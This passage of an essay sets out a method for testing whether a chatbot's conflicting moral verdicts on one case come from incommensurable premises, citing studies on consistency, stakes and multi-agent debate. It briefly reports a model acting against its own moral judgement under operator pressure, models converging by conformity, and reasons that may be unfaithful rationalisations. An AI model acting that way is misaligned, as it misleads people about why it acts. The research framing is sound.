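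Some mismatches will come from noise, so the tester needs a baseline for those too. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) shows how to find one. It compared what the open model OLMo-3 judged to be wrong with what the model did in the same scenario under pressure. OLMo-3 took the action it had judged wrong in 19% of scenarios. When the researchers removed the pressure, its judgements and actions still differed in 10%, so only about half the gap can be attributed to pressure. An explicit order from the operator raised the mismatch rate to 58%, which shows that the method can detect a large gap. The uncertainty ranges for the 19% and the 10% overlap. The researchers had also picked the scenarios by looking at OLMo-3's own actions, so the rates don't describe its behaviour in general.

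### Step 4: Ask what decides between the families

The tester now asks the chatbot what settles a conflict between honesty and a person's comfort. Suppose it answers that a lie is permissible if the truth could only cause pain and doesn't affect any decision the person still has to make. This could be a shared standard, but only if it passes three checks.

The chatbot has to give the same rule consistently across conversations. If it gives the rule in 90 conversations out of 100, the tester has a stable premise to test, but if the rule is different each time, the chatbot is probably improvising.

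People who hold either family of premises have to be able to accept the rule. "Choose whatever causes less suffering" would fail because it restates the welfare premise, which someone who starts from duty has already rejected. The tester has to ask people who hold each premise, rather than rely on the chatbot's prediction of what they would say. The tester should preferably ask before they learn what verdict the rule gives for Vera, so that they can't reject it just because they dislike the result.

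Finally, it has to predict the chatbot's verdicts on 100 new cases, which the tester writes. In some, the father still has to sign a will, and his choice depends on whether Leon has forgiven him. In others, knowing the truth would help him. The chatbot should give each verdict in about half the cases, so that guessing scores about 50%. If the chatbot called 70 of the lies permissible, a rule that permitted every lie would score 70%.

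Suppose the stated rule predicts 52 of the 100 verdicts. Guessing would usually score between 40 and 60, so this is no evidence that the chatbot follows the rule. Combined with the results of the earlier steps, it suggests that the chatbot moves between two premises and has no working rule for choosing between them. If people on both sides also reject the rule, and nobody can offer another, Vera's case is a candidate for incommensurable premises.

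Suppose instead that the rule predicts 90. Guessing would almost never predict that many, so the chatbot's verdicts do follow the rule, or something close to it. If people on both sides also accept the rule, the split over Vera's lie needs another explanation. Her father has no decision left to make, and the truth would only hurt him, so the rule permits the lie. The 44 answers that forbid it are then mistakes by a standard both sides accept, and a developer could correct them.

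Before interpreting either score, the tester has to know how consistent the chatbot's verdicts are on the new cases. No rule based only on the facts of a case can predict a verdict that changes when the facts stay the same. On Vera's own case, the best such rule would say "permissible" every time and be right 56% of the time. So the tester asks about each new case ten times and notes how often the more common verdict appears. If it appears 93% of the time on average, a score of 90% is close to the best possible, and 52% means that the stated rule misses whatever produces the steady verdicts. If it appears only 55% of the time, even 52% is close to the best possible, and the tester can't tell from these cases whether the rule works.

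Models may also be poor judges of their own rules. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that when models were given only a description of a situation, what they said about their own behaviour barely predicted it (a correlation of 0.04). Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did (0.35 versus 0.24). *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) found that eight chatbots ranked broad moral concerns in very similar ways, although Claude more often resisted giving a fixed ranking.

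So the tester should also collect rules from other sources, including other chatbots and the people who took part in the second check, and score them on the same cases. A rule that predicts 90% of the verdicts is useful whoever suggested it. But if another chatbot's rule predicts the verdicts as well as the model's own, the model's statement is no evidence that it was following the rule.

### Step 5: Change the stakes

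Someone who weighs honesty against comfort should change her verdict at some point as the stakes rise. In *The Staircase of Ethics*, Wu, Sheng and colleagues (2025) tested how models respond to rising stakes. They used GPT-4o to write 5,000 dilemmas with five stages each, kept 3,302 after checking them by hand, and gave those to nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3 70B. At each stage the model chose between two actions that the researchers had matched to different values, such as care and fairness, and it could see the earlier stages and its own earlier choices.

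The models' preferences shifted across the stages. On a scale from −0.5 to 0.5, where a higher score means the model chose a value more often, Gemini 2.0 Flash's score for fairness rose from 0.026 at the first stage to 0.182 at the last. Claude's score for sanctity fell from 0.02 to −0.083. Every model's score for care stayed between 0.13 and 0.24.

Wu and colleagues conclude that models don't rely on stable moral principles and instead imitate patterns in their training data. Part of their evidence is what they call a non-transitive cycle, in which DeepSeek-V3 chose care over sanctity 59% of the time, sanctity over fairness 57% of the time, and care over fairness 52% of the time. But these figures don't form a cycle, because they fit the ranking care, sanctity, fairness. The 52% is still lower than we would expect if the noise were the same for every pair.

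The experiment also can't show whether a model has a threshold, because the stages change more than the stakes. In one of the researchers' examples, you find a wallet when you badly need money. Then a stranger who doesn't seem to know the wallet claims it, and then he pulls a knife. By that point the question is whether to risk your life, not whether honesty matters more than need. A model that returns the wallet only at the end may have kept the same priorities throughout.

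A test for a threshold should change one quantity and keep the rest of the story the same. In Vera's case, the tester could vary how long her father would live with the truth, and start a new conversation each time so that the chatbot can't stick to its earlier answer. The table shows three invented patterns for how often the chatbot might permit the lie.

| | An hour | A day | A week | A month | A year |
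|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One rule with a threshold** | 2% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 98% |
| **Two families in fixed shares** | 56% | 56% | 56% | 56% | 56% |
| **Two families in changing shares** | 24% | 40% | 56% | 72% | 88% |

The top row is what we would expect from a chatbot that weighs honesty against suffering. In the middle row, half the answers argue from welfare and half from duty, and neither kind of answer changes with the stakes. All three patterns give about the same result at a week, so a tester who tried only that version couldn't tell them apart.

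The bottom row is the easiest to misread. The verdicts respond to the stakes, but only because longer suffering makes the chatbot more likely to start from welfare. The share of welfare arguments rises from 10% to 90%, while welfare arguments permit the lie 96% of the time and duty arguments 16% throughout. To detect this, the tester examines the welfare and duty arguments separately at each level. If the length of the father's suffering never appears in the duty arguments, the chatbot isn't weighing his suffering against honesty in those answers.

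A threshold also has to be stable. If it is about a week in one version of the story, it should stay near a week when the tester rewords the story or tells it from Leon's side. Even a stable threshold only shows that the chatbot behaves as if it had a rule. A strict Kantian has no threshold for lying and would ask why seven days of pain should justify a lie when six do not.

### Step 6: Let the rival arguments answer each other

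If two sides share a standard, discussion should help them find it. Researchers already have language models debate one another, usually to get better answers to questions of fact. In an early example, *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023), the models usually settled on one answer after several rounds. The researchers found them rather "agreeable", perhaps because developers had trained them to be helpful. Prompts that made the models more stubborn led to longer debates and better answers.

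This agreeableness makes convergence hard to interpret. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) had three copies of the same model discuss 2,400 questions, and compared the results with copies that reconsidered alone for the same number of rounds. They tested three small models: Qwen3.5-9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 E4B. Some questions had a reference answer, and others were moral trade-offs with no agreed answer. One of these trade-offs was whether a school should group pupils by ability from age 11 if this raised average results but widened the gap between the strongest and weakest pupils.

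Compared with reconsidering alone, debate among copies of Qwen3.5-9B raised the share of unanimous groups by 37 percentage points on moral trade-offs and by 20 points on academic reasoning questions. It added almost nothing on clear moral norms, where the copies already agreed. If shared standards produced the agreement, debate should have added the most on questions with a right answer, not on trade-offs. The difference may be partly because the copies disagreed more about trade-offs to begin with, which left more room to converge. Still, a tester who took agreement as a sign of a shared standard would conclude that models share standards most on the hardest moral questions.

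Other results suggest that much of the convergence is not persuasion:

- When Qwen3.5-9B changed its answer in a debate, it was already leaning towards the new answer 65% of the time before it had written any reasoning of its own, compared with 22% when it reconsidered alone.
- When the three copies began with a two-to-one split and ended unanimous, the original majority won 73% to 83% of the time, depending on the model.
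- In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), a single round removed almost all disagreement. Most of this came from giving the models a second attempt and from their moving towards the answers on display, and the arguments added little.

But Batra and colleagues found that the reasoning in another copy's message influenced Qwen3.5-9B about twice as much as the bare answer did, so the arguments had some effect.

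Whether two different models agree in a debate depends heavily on the format. Sachdeva and van Nuenen had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash discuss 1,000 Reddit quarrels that had divided human commenters. When two models answered at the same time, between 9% and 17% of the debates ended four rounds without agreement, and GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in at most 3.1% of these debates. But when the models took turns and GPT-4.1 answered after Claude, they agreed in the first round nearly 90% of the time, compared with 40% when GPT-4.1 went first.

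In debates that began with disagreement, the overlap between the values the models cited rose by 30% to 60% when they reached consensus, and by only 6% to 17% when they didn't. The models might have found common ground, but a model that adopts another's verdict could easily adopt its reasons too.

To allow for these problems in Vera's case, the tester could set up a debate in which one copy of the chatbot argues from welfare and another from duty. Each sees the other's argument but not its verdict. A third copy reconsiders alone, which shows how many verdicts would have changed without the debate. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) uses this method to separate the two kinds of change for GPT-4o. At the end, each copy gives a verdict that it is told the others won't see, as in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), in case it had agreed only to be polite.

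The tester then runs the same debate on the city question and other disputes with a known standard. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) offers a way to choose them by separating propositions of fact, which evidence could settle in principle, from propositions of value and policy. The factual disputes should start with about the same split as the moral ones, so that both have the same room to converge.

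The tester can also vary the number of copies on each side, running the debate first with two copies arguing from welfare and one from duty, then with the numbers reversed. If the larger side wins both times, the copies are following the majority. If welfare wins both times, its argument has some advantage, and the tester should check the duty copies' replies when they concede. A reply such as "I accept that honesty matters less when he has no decisions left to make" contains a possible standard, which can go back to step 4, while "You make a good point" does not.

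A judge would not solve the problem. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (Giovannelli and Kent, 2026) describes a debate system in which users choose the ethical theory that the judge applies, and that theory largely determined the direction of the debates. A judge who applied utilitarianism to Vera's case would be using the welfare premise to decide whether the welfare premise should take priority.

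### From results to a diagnosis

The table shows how the steps fit together. Each diagnosis assumes that the answers have passed the checks for noise and valid reasoning.

| What the tester finds | Diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Verdicts vary as much within each family as across all the answers | Premises don't explain the variation, which may be noise or sensitivity to wording |
| Verdicts follow the families, and a rule that both sides accept predicts new cases | Contradictory verdicts that the shared standard can correct |
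| Verdicts follow the families, and a rule that only one side accepts predicts new cases | The chatbot mostly takes that side, and the premises may still be incommensurable |
| Verdicts follow the families, and no rule predicts new cases or wins acceptance from both sides | Contradictory verdicts from premises that are probably incommensurable |
| Verdicts hardly vary, and both sides accept the rule behind them | A settled answer, as far as the two sides are concerned |
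| Verdicts hardly vary, and the other side rejects every rule offered for them | Probably incommensurable premises that a consistency test would miss |

The last row matters because a model can reach steady verdicts by leaving out one side. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared the values in people's and models' reasons, using a list of 60, and found that the models drew on a narrower set. If a chatbot always argues from welfare, the tester will find one family and no disagreement, even if many people would argue from duty. Ryan SangBaek Kim makes a similar distinction in *The curve was stable the judgment was not*, a note on his 2026 study of normative conflict in models, between a system that can still hold on to a hard problem and one that has quietly made it disappear. To find these cases, the tester has to collect arguments from people as well as from the chatbot, and ask the chatbot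 to respond to the ones it never gives.

### Checking the test on invented rules

Nobody knows which real moral disputes lack a shared standard, so a tester can't use them to find out how often the procedure gives the right answer. She could use invented disputes instead.

Suppose an imaginary town allots market stalls by two rules. One group of traders holds that a trader with a blue seal chooses before a trader without one. Another holds that whoever rang the town bell first chooses first. In one version of the town's laws, both groups accept a tie-breaking rule: the bell order decides if the traders rang more than an hour apart, and otherwise the seal decides. The other version has no tie-breaking rule, and each group rejects the other group's rule. The tester writes many such pairs of laws and gives each version to a chatbot. A colleague who doesn't know which version is which carries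 out the six steps.

The rules should be arbitrary. If one rule favoured traders whose fish would rot, a chatbot might settle conflicts by common sense, a standard the tester hadn't meant to include. It is also worth adding versions in which the tie-breaking rule is hard to find, for example because the laws mention it only in an account of an old quarrel.

Suppose the colleague correctly reports a missing standard for 36 of 40 sets of laws without a tie-breaking rule, and wrongly reports one for 8 of 40 sets that have such a rule. The value of these reports depends on how common missing standards are. If 100 of 1,000 real disputes lack a standard, then at the same rates the test will flag 90 of them, along with 180 of the other 900. Only one in three flagged disputes would then lack a standard.

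A chatbot that reads two rules in a prompt is in a different position from one that absorbed rival moral arguments from millions of texts. Researchers could get closer to the second case by training small open models on documents written as if by followers of each rule, with and without documents in which both groups accept the tie-breaker. Even a good result would show only that the test can detect a missing rule, not that moral disputes work like the market-stall example.

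### Objections

Outputs can't prove that a standard is missing, because the chatbot may follow a rule that it can't put into words, or people may find one later. The tester can look for unstated rules by recording the features of each new case, such as how long the father will live and whether he has decisions to make, and fitting a formula that predicts the verdicts. If the formula scores 90% where the chatbot's own rule scored 52%, the verdicts have a pattern that the rule doesn't explain. But a formula with enough features can fit almost anything, so the tester should score it on cases she didn't use to fit it, and then ask whether people on either side would accept it as a reason. If nothing works, she can report which standards she tried and who rejected them, which is weaker than proving that there are none.

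The chatbot's stated reasons may also be unfaithful. This affects step 2 most, because a chatbot that picked a verdict first and then found a suitable argument would produce the same drop from 0.49 to 0.17. The tester can check by making the chatbot begin its answer with "what matters most is how much he suffers" or "what matters most is that she doesn't deceive him", and letting it continue. If the two openings permit the lie about 96% and 16% of the time, as the two families did, the premise can produce the verdict. If both permit it about 56% of the time, the families only described the answers. The opening may also hint at which verdict the tester wants, so she should try it on the city question too.

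The sorting also depends on which families the tester expects to find. If she expects appeals to welfare and duty, she will sort the answers into those two families, and an argument about what a loving daughter would do may end up in either. Dividing the answers more finely will always seem to explain more of the disagreement. If each of 100 answers had its own family, disagreement within families would be zero. The tester can limit both problems by defining the families using half the answers and measuring disagreement in the other half, and by having people with different moral views draw up their own families. If the diagnosis depends on whose families she uses, she should say so.

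MacIntyre would probably object to the whole procedure, because he came to think that standards of rational argument belong to traditions, which leaves no neutral standard for a tester to find. But step 4 requires only a standard that both sides accept, possibly for different reasons. Someone who starts from duty might accept the rule about Vera's father because a lie that affects none of his decisions doesn't interfere with his choices, and someone who starts from welfare might accept it because it prevents pain.

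A more serious difficulty is that one tradition can defeat another without a shared standard, when the losing side fails by its own standards. The six steps would miss this. The tester could also ask each copy in the step 6 debate to name a problem that its own side has failed to solve by its own standards, and to say whether the other side can solve it. A chatbot could probably produce a fluent answer, but a Kantian or a utilitarian would have to decide whether the problem is real, whether her own tradition can solve it, and whether the failure is bad enough to make her change her mind.
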